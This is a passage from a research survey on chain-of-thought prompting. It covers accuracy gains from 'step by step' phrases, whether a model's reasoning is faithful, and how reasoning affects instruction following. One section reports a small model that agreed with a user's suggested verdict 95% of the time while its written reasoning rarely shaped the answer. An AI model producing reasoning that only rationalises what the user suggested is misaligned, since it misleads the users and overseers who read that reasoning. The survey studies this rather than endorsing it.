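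The phrase raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Google's PaLM improved by similar amounts. But on easier arithmetic problems, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on one set and fell by 2.6 on another, and on commonsense questions it fell by about 4 points.

Some of the other gains depended on how the researchers extracted the answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% when the second prompt matched the question format. With the plain wording "The answer is", it lowered the score from 54.3% to 52.3%. The 12.7% baseline is far below guessing, which probably reflects unusable replies more than poor reasoning, as with GPT-3's yes/no answers in the 2023 study. The gains on MultiArith and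 GSM8K were about the same with either wording.

The most useful part of the paper for directional testing is its comparison of 16 opening sentences on MultiArith. Some encouraged reasoning, some discouraged or misdirected it, and some were irrelevant to the task. The table lists most of them.

| Kind | Opening sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
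| Instructive | First, | 77.3% |
| Instructive | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Instructive | Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Instructive | Let's think | 57.5% |
| Instructive | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Misleading | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| Misleading | Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7% |
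| Misleading | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |
| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Irrelevant | Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| Irrelevant | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| None | (no opening sentence) | 17.7% |

The irrelevant sentences serve as controls, and none of them raised the score, so the gain did not come merely from adding text before the answer. In effect, Kojima and colleagues paired a directional expectation test (DIR), in which encouragement to reason should raise accuracy, with an invariance test (INV), in which a remark about a restaurant should not change it.

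The misleading sentences are less informative, because a model that obeys the instruction to reach an incorrect answer will score badly however well it reasons. Scores also varied widely among the instructive sentences. "The answer is after the proof" scored 33 points lower than the best sentence, so a tester who had tried only that wording would have reported a much smaller effect.

All these figures come from one model and one set of problems. Kojima and colleagues tested the misleading and irrelevant sentences in August 2022, three or four months after the others. OpenAI could have changed the service they used in the meantime, but a change large enough to explain a 60-point gap seems unlikely.

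A phrase that is meaningless to a human reader can work as an instruction to reason for a model if it appears in the right places in the training text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) replaced every "step by step" in a body of training text with "duck duck goose" and retrained an open model, Olmo-3-7B, on it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy with "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%. Accuracy with "Think step by step" also rose, from 12.2% to 14.9%, even though the edited text no longer contained "step by step", so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the replacement.

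### The Wharton study

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested the request on eight newer models. Their study, from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at the level of a PhD. Each model answered each question 25 times under each of three conditions:

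- The direct prompt told it to "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
- The step-by-step prompt was "Think step by step."
- The default condition added no instruction and also dropped a rule about how to word the answer.

Among the five models that were not reasoning models, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant. Repeating the questions did not reduce the noise from having only 198 questions.

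The three reasoning models changed much less. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also added roughly 10 to 20 seconds to their replies, an increase of 20% to 80%. It added 5 to 15 seconds to the other five models' replies, an increase of 35% to 600%.

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right all 25 times. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points (20 questions) and GPT-4o did not change significantly. The other three non-reasoning models got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2 points (34 questions), and Gemini 2.0 Flash got significantly fewer questions right every time, even though it had the largest gain in average accuracy. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 13.1 points.

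Average accuracy can rise while consistency falls if a prompt helps with hard questions but causes occasional errors on easy ones. Here is an invented example with one hard question and one easy question, each asked 25 times with each prompt.

| Prompt | Easy question | Hard question | Average accuracy | Right more than half the time | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 50% | 1 question | 1 question |
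| Step by step | 24 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 68% | 1 question | none |

The same replies show an improvement, no change or a deterioration, depending on the measure. A tester who picks the measure afterwards can therefore support any of these conclusions, so the expectation has to include the measure as well as the direction.

The count of perfect questions is a strict measure, because a model that gets a question right 99% of the time has only a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78). If a prompt made a model wrong 1% of the time on every question it had previously never missed, the count would drop by about a fifth, although hardly any individual user would notice. For someone who runs the same check thousands of times and can't tolerate mistakes, that drop might matter more than the rise in the average.

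### Better than what?

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved relative to a prompt that told them not to think. Few users write such a prompt. In the default condition, models usually wrote some short reasoning before answering, and Meincke and colleagues report that asking these models for step-by-step reasoning had little effect. Much of the 13.5-point gain may therefore reflect the harm of forbidding reasoning rather than the benefit of requesting it. The default condition also removed the rule about wording, so differences from it may not be due to reasoning alone.

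The right baseline depends on the expectation. A tester should compare replies with and without reasoning to find out whether reasoning helps. If the aim is to find out whether a user should bother to add the phrase, the tester should compare replies to the prompt with the phrase against replies to what the user would otherwise have written.

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the second kind of comparison with three small models from 2024. They gave each model GSM8K problems alone, with "Let's think step by step", and with worked examples written by people, the original form of chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. The table shows each model's best score with any number of worked examples from the dataset.

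| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped Llama most. In one sample problem, Llama began with a wrong answer, reached the right one in its explanation, and then returned to the wrong one. Mathstral, whose training had focused on mathematical reasoning, worked through the same problem step by step without the request.

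Worked examples made Mathstral about ten points worse than no prompt. In 2022, the same kind of prompt scored highest in experiments by Kojima and colleagues, with 93.0% on MultiArith. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples now distract a capable model because it has to imitate their style and format while solving the problem. Their case is weaker for Qwen2.5. They report its best score with worked examples as 83.4%, but their results include one of 87.6%, only one point below the score with no prompt.

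Some of the largest differences again come from how the answers were scored. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer after four hash signs, the format used in the dataset, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final answer as a number.

### Reasoning models since the Wharton study

Nobody seems to have repeated the Wharton design on models released in 2026. The closest later test is in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026), which added "think step-by-step" to prompts for four reasoning models. Ma and Hewitt used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and a set of competition math problems, MATH. In another condition, they forced the three open models to skip their reasoning. The table gives accuracy on TriviaQA and MATH, with an asterisk where the phrase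 made a significant difference by McNemar's test.

| Model | TriviaQA: no reasoning | Default | With phrase | MATH: no reasoning | Default | With phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2%* | 25.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1%* | 71.6% | 85.8% | 84.8%* |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% | 65.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.8% | 91.5%* | – | 90.4% | 91.6%* |

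For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH, reasoning raised the score by 55 points, while the phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning added nothing. A tester who compared the phrase with suppressed reasoning would have attributed almost all of the 55 points to the phrase. The smallest model gained nothing from its reasoning on MATH, perhaps because it could still write out its working in the reply when reasoning was suppressed.

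The phrase raised accuracy on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points. Ma and Hewitt conclude that it improves recall of facts but not mathematics, because developers have trained reasoning models more on mathematics than on recalling facts. GPT-5.2 does not fit this account, since it gained 1.2 points on MATH and 0.7 on TriviaQA, and both gains were significant.

Even a statistically significant gain of one point means only about one more right answer in a hundred. The experiment also tested only one wording and had no control prompt, and an irrelevant remark could plausibly change the score by as much.

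### Do the examples have to make sense?

If a prompt raises accuracy, the model may be reasoning its way to the answer. Researchers first tested this explanation by giving models worked examples with bad logic. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) found that models still did surprisingly well with such examples. They scored 4 to 16 points lower on all five measures when the wording of the examples was out of order or off topic.

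Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on harder problems in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, because critics had objected that the earlier tasks were few and easy. They used 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and one model, OpenAI's Codex. For each task, they made the reasoning in three worked examples invalid but kept the correct answers. One altered example includes the false step that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018.

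On average, examples with valid reasoning worked best, those with invalid reasoning worked almost as well, and both worked better than examples that gave only answers. While preparing the prompts, the researchers found errors in at least three of the supposedly valid sets from earlier work. One set gives −61 times −3 as 123. The product is 183, but 123 was the right answer to the original problem, and earlier researchers had used the example without noticing the error.

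Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main cause of the gains. A model can learn from a bad example to work through a problem in stages, and then do so correctly. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports this pattern, with models writing similar reasoning after invalid and valid examples. These experiments altered the steps in the prompt, so they don't show whether the steps in the reply matter.

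### Altering the model's own steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the steps in the reply. They had a large Anthropic model reason through multiple-choice questions from eight tasks, 100 times per question. Then they changed the reasoning and asked for the final answer again, in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, including before the first.
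- They put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- They had another model reword it.

The table compares the effect of reasoning on accuracy with the effect of the first two changes on the answer. The last two columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

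| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | +15.3 points | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | +1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | +3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | +2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
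| ARC Challenge (science) | +2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (science) | +0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On algebra, the written steps clearly affected the model's answers, changing more than 60% of those it would have given without them. One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. The right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written steps, it calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the options, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

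On the three science tasks, the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers. The model mostly wrote out support for answers it would have given anyway.

LogiQA shows why accuracy and the influence of the steps need separate tests. Cutting the reasoning changed many answers, yet accuracy was only one point higher with reasoning than without it, so reasoning must have lost almost as many right answers as it gained.

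The dots are a control for the steps, as the irrelevant sentences were for the prompt. A row of dots as long as the reasoning did not help, and on some tasks it lowered accuracy slightly. It should have helped if models merely benefited from more computation before answering. Rewording the reasoning made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to come from its content. One reservation is that the model had not been trained to use dots.

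Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. The larger model could presumably answer more questions without working them out. All these models are from 2023 and none was a reasoning model in the current sense, so the percentages don't carry over to newer systems.

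*Answer First, Reason Later* provides more recent evidence that steps help most when they come before the answer. It tests a diffusion language model, which can fill in the parts of a reply in any order. With the step-by-step prompt, accuracy on GSM8K was 72.9% when the model could use any order and 85.4% when it had to finish each block of 32 tokens before starting the next. With the direct prompt, whose replies contained no steps, accuracy was 45.7% either way.

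### Which steps change the outcome?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps without altering them. They stopped a reply after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached a particular answer. The importance of a step is

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

where V(*s*) is the chance of reaching the answer from the text so far and Q(*s*, *a*) is the chance once the model has added step *a*. The answer in question can be the correct one or the one the original reply gave. The researchers mostly used the latter, because it also shows how a model arrives at a wrong answer.

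In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again. This did not change its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, giving that sentence an importance of 0.42.

Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of reaching the answer. When that chance is near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, or about 10 for the difference between two such estimates. Du and colleagues therefore grouped neighbouring steps into stretches where the chance was steady and looked for jumps between the stretches. They called a step consequential if the jump was at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points.

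They applied this to mathematics problems and small Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, about 2% of steps were consequential with its reasoning mode off, and a smaller share were with it on. But a reply had dozens of steps or more, and on the hardest competition problems almost every reply had at least one consequential step. Many small improvements can also add up without any of them passing the 10-point threshold.

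Du and colleagues also tracked the chance of a correct answer through each reply. It stayed above one half from the first step to the last in 24% of the smallest model's replies, and in 61% with reasoning mode on. They infer that reasoning mode and larger size help because more problems are then "effectively solved before the response begins".

The measurement does not fully support that claim. A high chance at the first step means that the model will probably get the right answer if it writes out its reasoning, not that it could answer without reasoning. The researchers give the example of a logical expression that a strong model can evaluate from any point. Every step may be necessary, yet each has zero importance by their measure, because the model would have written an equivalent one anyway. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's score on MATH fell from 81% to 26%, which shows that steps can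 matter a lot together even if single steps rarely change the outcome.

Reasoning steps can also have no influence on the answer. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with reasoning mode on, 100 accounts of personal disputes and asked who was in the wrong. When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, 58% of the model's replies contained a consequential step. When it did, the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time, and only 15% of its replies contained a consequential step. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases the answer was fixed from the start.

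A tester can't reliably identify such cases by reading the replies. The researchers asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone, and even the best scored far below the limit set by noise in the data. Models trained for this task did reasonably well on replies with wrong answers but poorly on replies with right ones.

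## How reasoning affects obedience to other instructions

A prompt can ask for both step-by-step reasoning and an answer of a particular type or form. A tester who checks these requests in separate experiments won't learn how often a single reply satisfies both. If 80% of replies are correct and 50% follow the requested form, the share that does both could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

One prompt from ComplexBench, a set of prompts with several requirements each, illustrates the problem. A family has 20 members, each with at least one pet, and 32 pets in total. The model must work out step by step the maximum number of members who could have three pets. The whole reply, including the steps, must be in double quotation marks and no longer than 200 characters.

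Suppose that, without the request for steps, a model divides 32 by 3 and replies "10". The reply is short enough but wrong, because the other ten people would have only two pets between them. With the request, the model gives everyone one pet, which leaves 12, and then divides by two because each owner of three pets needs two more. The reasoning leads it to the right answer, 6, but makes the reply too long, at 400 characters. The model could have met both requests, since "20 × 1 = 20, 32 − 20 = 12, 12 ÷ 2 = 6" is short enough.

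These replies are invented, but *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics problems with added constraints. When models that reason step by step failed, they had often solved the problem correctly but broken a requirement for the output. When models that answer directly failed, they were more likely to have reasoned wrongly.

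### Thinking about the constraints first

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps models follow instructions. They used IFEval, which has constraints that a program can check, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 prompts with constraints that can depend on one another. Models answered each prompt both directly and after being told to think step by step about its constraints. The table shows the percentage of constraints each model satisfied, for nine of the 13 models in their results.

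| Model | IFEval: direct | With reasoning | ComplexBench: direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
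| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 38.8 |

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on IFEval with reasoning, and Li and colleagues report that every model did worse on ComplexBench. A tester would probably have predicted the opposite, because the prompt told models to reason about the constraints. But it also told them to label their reasoning and their answer, and this extra formatting may account for some of the loss.

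Built-in reasoning made much less difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% on IFEval with its thinking mode on and 90.6% with it off. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek V3, the model it was built on. IFEval has only about 830 constraints, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also read the replies to see which constraints models followed better or worse after reasoning. Reasoning helped models produce valid JSON, use a rare letter a set number of times, and override habits of ordinary writing. For example, when asked to end a cover letter with an exact phrase, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop if it answered directly but left it out after reasoning about the constraint. Reasoning made compliance worse when a model planned the content and neglected simple rules, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. It also led models to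 add helpful extras that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply meant to be entirely in another language.

Some of the apparent harm comes from the scoring. In one example, the model had to write an Italian haiku without commas. The poem had none, but the reply failed because the reasoning before the poem contained commas. If this happened often, the reported losses are too large.

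### Attention to the constraint

When a language model writes a token, it assigns each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token contributes. Li and colleagues measured the average attention to the words that state a constraint while the model was writing its answer. They then calculated the drop caused by reasoning as

Δβ = β(direct answer) − β(answer after reasoning)

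where β is this average. The drop was positive in most cases, so models usually gave the constraint less attention after reasoning.

Some drop in attention to the instructions is expected, because attention weights add up to one and the reasoning adds many tokens that take a share of them. The drop was larger when reasoning made compliance worse than when it improved compliance, which is better evidence of a link between attention and compliance. But the published comparisons come from two small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and they don't show that the lower attention caused the failures.

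### Four remedies

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover the lost compliance. (Their counts refer to 14 models, although their results list 13.)

- They put three or four worked examples in the prompt. This helped some models on IFEval but lowered the scores of all four Llama models by 22 to 33 points.
- They asked the model to review its answer and revise it if necessary. This improved 11 of 14 models on IFEval but made 10 of 14 worse on ComplexBench.
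- They let the model decide from the prompt whether to reason. This improved 10 of 14 models on IFEval and all of them on ComplexBench, though models often chose to reason when it didn't help.
- They trained a separate program for each model to make that decision. This improved nearly all the models on both sets and was the most reliable remedy.

These improvements are relative to always reasoning. With the trained program, 10 of the 13 models still scored lower on IFEval than when they never reasoned. Reviewing the answer did better, with seven models scoring higher than without reasoning. If only compliance matters, leaving out the reasoning is usually simpler. The remedies are more useful when the task also requires reasoning, but the study did not measure whether they kept the answers correct.

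### Mathematics problems with constraints

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured both compliance and correctness. Its benchmark, MathIF, adds checkable constraints to 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions. For example, a model might have to solve a problem in lower case, without commas, and end with a particular phrase. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third two and a third three.

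If a problem has *n* constraints and I(Cᵢ) is 1 when the reply satisfies constraint *i* and 0 when it does not, the two measures of compliance are

hard accuracy = I(C₁) × I(C₂) × … × I(Cₙ)

soft accuracy = [I(C₁) + I(C₂) + … + I(Cₙ)] / *n*

A reply that satisfies two of three constraints therefore gets 0 for hard accuracy and 0.67 for soft accuracy.

Qwen3-14B did best among 23 open reasoning models, but it satisfied every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems. Compliance was lower on harder problems. Hard accuracy, the share of problems on which a model satisfies every constraint, also fell as the number of constraints rose. It would fall even if the constraints did not interfere with each other, because a model that satisfies each constraint 60% of the time would satisfy three independent ones only 22% of the time. Soft accuracy, the average share of constraints satisfied, stayed the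 same or rose.

Fu and colleagues sorted four models' replies by whether they were correct and whether they followed the instructions. Few replies met both criteria, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a trade-off between the two. But low scores alone could produce this pattern. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was correct on 36% of the problems and followed the instructions on 22%. If the two were unrelated, about 8% of its replies would meet both criteria, 28% would only be correct and 14% would only follow the instructions.

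Their training experiments are better evidence of a tradeoff. They trained some models to imitate long worked solutions, some with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards right answers, and some with both methods. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Added training | All constraints satisfied | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.9% | 23.1% |
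| Imitation, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| RL only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| RL with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The three other starting models satisfied all the constraints on only 9% to 10% of the problems, so their compliance could not fall far. Training for correctness lowered their scores by at most nine problems out of 420. Although compliance fell in every case except one, only the 7-billion-parameter model in the table shows a large effect. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which gained four problems from RL with the reward for marking off the reasoning.

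Models also tended to comply less when they reasoned for longer. That could be because harder problems need more reasoning, so Fu and colleagues varied the length directly. Whenever a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The more often they did this, the lower its soft accuracy on primary-school problems. In another experiment, they continued the model's training with different limits on the length of its replies. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it satisfied all the constraints on 19.0% of the problems, and its mathematics accuracy was 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%.

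Finally, Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then satisfied all the constraints on 59.3% of the problems instead of 43.8% (65 more problems), but its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8% (26 fewer). The small DeepSeek-R1 model gained 4.5 points in compliance and lost 9.3 in correctness. Fu and colleagues call the loss of correctness modest, which is hard to reconcile with the results for their third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. It lost 22 points in correctness and gained less than one point in soft accuracy.

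### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control the reasoning, for example by having the model reason in French so that they can follow it. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested six such instructions on 300 mathematics and science questions:

- reason in a given language
- stay under a word limit
- end the reasoning with a given disclaimer
- write the reasoning as JSON
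- use only capital letters
- use no commas

When the same instructions applied to an explanation in the main response, six open reasoning models followed them in 57.3% of responses on average, compared with only 15.6% of reasoning traces when the instructions applied to the reasoning. The best model, Qwen3-235B, followed them in just under 25% of its reasoning traces and 78.7% of its responses. No model ever followed instructions to reason in JSON or in capital letters. When told to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the limit by discussing the instruction, then correctly answered 15.

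Even these low scores include some accidental compliance. English was the requested language in 14 of the 52 language questions, so a model that always reasoned in English would pass 27% of them. Kwon and colleagues also set the word limits so that about a fifth of one model's reasoning traces would meet them without any instruction. A model that ignored all six instructions could therefore score about 8% overall.

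Models followed the instructions less often on harder sets of questions. The correlation between accuracy and compliance was positive for all six models and averaged 0.78. It remained positive when the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning, though it fell to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1. Each correlation is based on only five sets of questions, so the link with difficulty is plausible but not well established for any single model.

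Telling models that they had broken the instruction and letting them try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%. Part of the gain came from shorter reasoning on the second attempt, which made the word limit easier to meet.

Fine-tuning (further training) on only 238 examples of reasoning that followed the instructions raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With about 950 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a 2026 study that included proprietary models, also found that models followed instructions less well in their reasoning than in their final answers.

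### Distance, training or capacity?

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much distance between the constraint and the answer. Repeating the constraint closer to the answer improved compliance, as this explanation predicts, but it also reminded the model of the constraint. To separate the two effects, a tester could repeat the constraint at the start of the prompt, which would remind the model without bringing the constraint closer to the answer.

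*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) better isolates the effect of distance. Inserting neutral filler between a useful step in a model's reasoning and its answer reduced attention to that step. But the experiment did not measure attention to the user's instructions, and less attention doesn't necessarily mean less compliance. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance. Distance also can't explain why models in the ReasonIF test ignored the rule about capital letters, since the reasoning starts right after the prompt.

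More attention to constraints does not always help. Qi and colleagues took problems that a model had solved and added constraints that its solution already satisfied. The model then failed some of those problems, and it gave the constraints more attention in its failed replies than in its successful ones. Too much attention to constraints may distract a model from the problem, even though too little may lead it to break them. The model may also attend more to the constraints because it is already struggling with the problem.

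The training explanation is that developers reward reasoning models for correct answers but not for following other instructions. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues theoretically that a skill can deteriorate under training that does not reward it, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with this. If this is the cause, rewarding models for following instructions as well should help. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) used RL to improve reasoning models' instruction following and reports no loss in reasoning performance.

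Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off rules out training differences as an explanation. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking mode on and off, scoring only the final answers. The share of prompts on which a model satisfied every constraint was 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points lower with thinking on. Even the largest drop, for Qwen3-1.7B, was not statistically significant. With thinking on, that model passed about 45 prompts it had otherwise failed and failed about 64 it had otherwise passed (sign test, p ≈ 0.08). Four models from the Hunyuan family did as well or better with thinking on.

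These averages are small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points on constraints that need planning, such as reaching a word count, but lowered it by 8.5 points on constraints that a single slip can break, such as using no commas. Senthil Kumar defined the two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models. The pattern partly contradicts the examples from Li and colleagues, in which reasoning helped with exact endings and quotation marks.

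Much of the 8.5-point loss seems to come from longer answers, which have more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points. This comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it may understate the remaining effect.

The last explanation, which Fan gave for the effect of JSON, is that the two tasks compete for limited capacity. Lower compliance on harder problems fits this, as does the loss of correctness when Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint. But if capacity were the main limit, reasoning should do the most harm to constraints that need continuous counting and planning, and those are the ones it helped. After fine-tuning on 238 examples, GPT-OSS-20B also went from never reasoning in capital letters to doing so 35% of the time, which is hard to explain if it lacked the capacity.

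Training and reasoning itself both seem to matter, and the experiments separate their effects. However, they do not distinguish the effect of distance from that of lacking a reminder, and none of them varies capacity while keeping the model's training the same.

### Newer models

The main experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and later evidence is mixed. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted 660 broken instructions for GPT-5, 812 for the older o4-mini and 1,061 for DeepSeek-R1. Newer reasoning models may comply more often, but these models differ in many ways, so the counts don't show whether reasoning itself has become less harmful.

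Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more informative. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 90% without reasoning and 82% with it when the prompt contained one example. The paper attributes such losses to variation in the form of the answers. Reasoning made no difference for Gemma 4 31B.

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested translation with prompts that supplied a meaning for a word and sometimes told the model to ignore that meaning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 used the supplied meaning in 29% of the cases where it was told to ignore it. With reasoning, it never did. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, which used the supplied meaning in 98.6% of all cases with thinking on. A fifth of the prompts told it to ignore the meaning, so it must have disobeyed at least 93% of those.

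## Asking in several rounds: does preparation help or mislead?

In the 2023 multi-round test, Tan and colleagues had a model describe the key nouns in a question before answering it. Multi-round questioning also covers two other procedures, and a result for one may not apply to the others. The question "Where was the director of *Alien* born?" can illustrate all three.

In elicitation, the procedure Tan and colleagues used, the user asks for background facts before asking the full question. For example, the user writes "Tell me about the film *Alien*", and the model replies that it is a 1979 science-fiction film directed by Ridley Scott. The user then asks "Where was the director of *Alien* born?", and the model replies "South Shields, England".

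In decomposition, the user breaks the question into smaller ones. The user asks "Who directed *Alien*?" and the model replies "Ridley Scott". The user then asks "Where was Ridley Scott born?" and gets the same final answer. The second question depends on the first reply, so the user can't write it in advance.

In piecemeal questioning, the user reveals the question over several messages, and the model lacks necessary information until the last one. For example, the user writes "I'd like to know where a film director was born", and the model guesses that the user means Steven Spielberg, who was born in Cincinnati. The user then adds "The one who made *Alien*", and the model has to drop its guess and start again.

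### How the first reply affects the second

A chat model normally receives the whole conversation each time it replies, including its own earlier replies. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the user's two messages and *f* is the model, its replies are

*a*₁ = *f*(*q*₁)

*a*₂ = *f*(*q*₁, *a*₁, *q*₂)

If *a*₁ names Ridley Scott, the model only has to recall where he was born. If *a*₁ names James Cameron, who directed the sequel, the model may answer with Cameron's birthplace, Kapuskasing, Ontario.

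Such errors do carry over in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined 729 replies by GPT-5.2 to users' messages. Another model judged that 14.3% of them repeated or relied on something wrong or unsuitable from an earlier reply. In 27 cases, the problem was a factual error.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer found any of the 96 errors tested. The length of the conversation therefore doesn't seem to have caused the errors, but the replacement also removed the false facts that GPT-5.2 could have repeated. Some errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original conversation, but the researchers did not check this.

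A question that depends on several facts gives a model more chances to go wrong. If it recalls each fact correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get both facts right for 64% of two-fact questions and all four right for 41% of four-fact questions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) reports a similar decline for ten models answering from memory. Their average score was 19.2 on questions that required two facts, 15.9 with three and 11.4 with four. These are F1 scores out of 100, which here measure word overlap between an answer and the reference.

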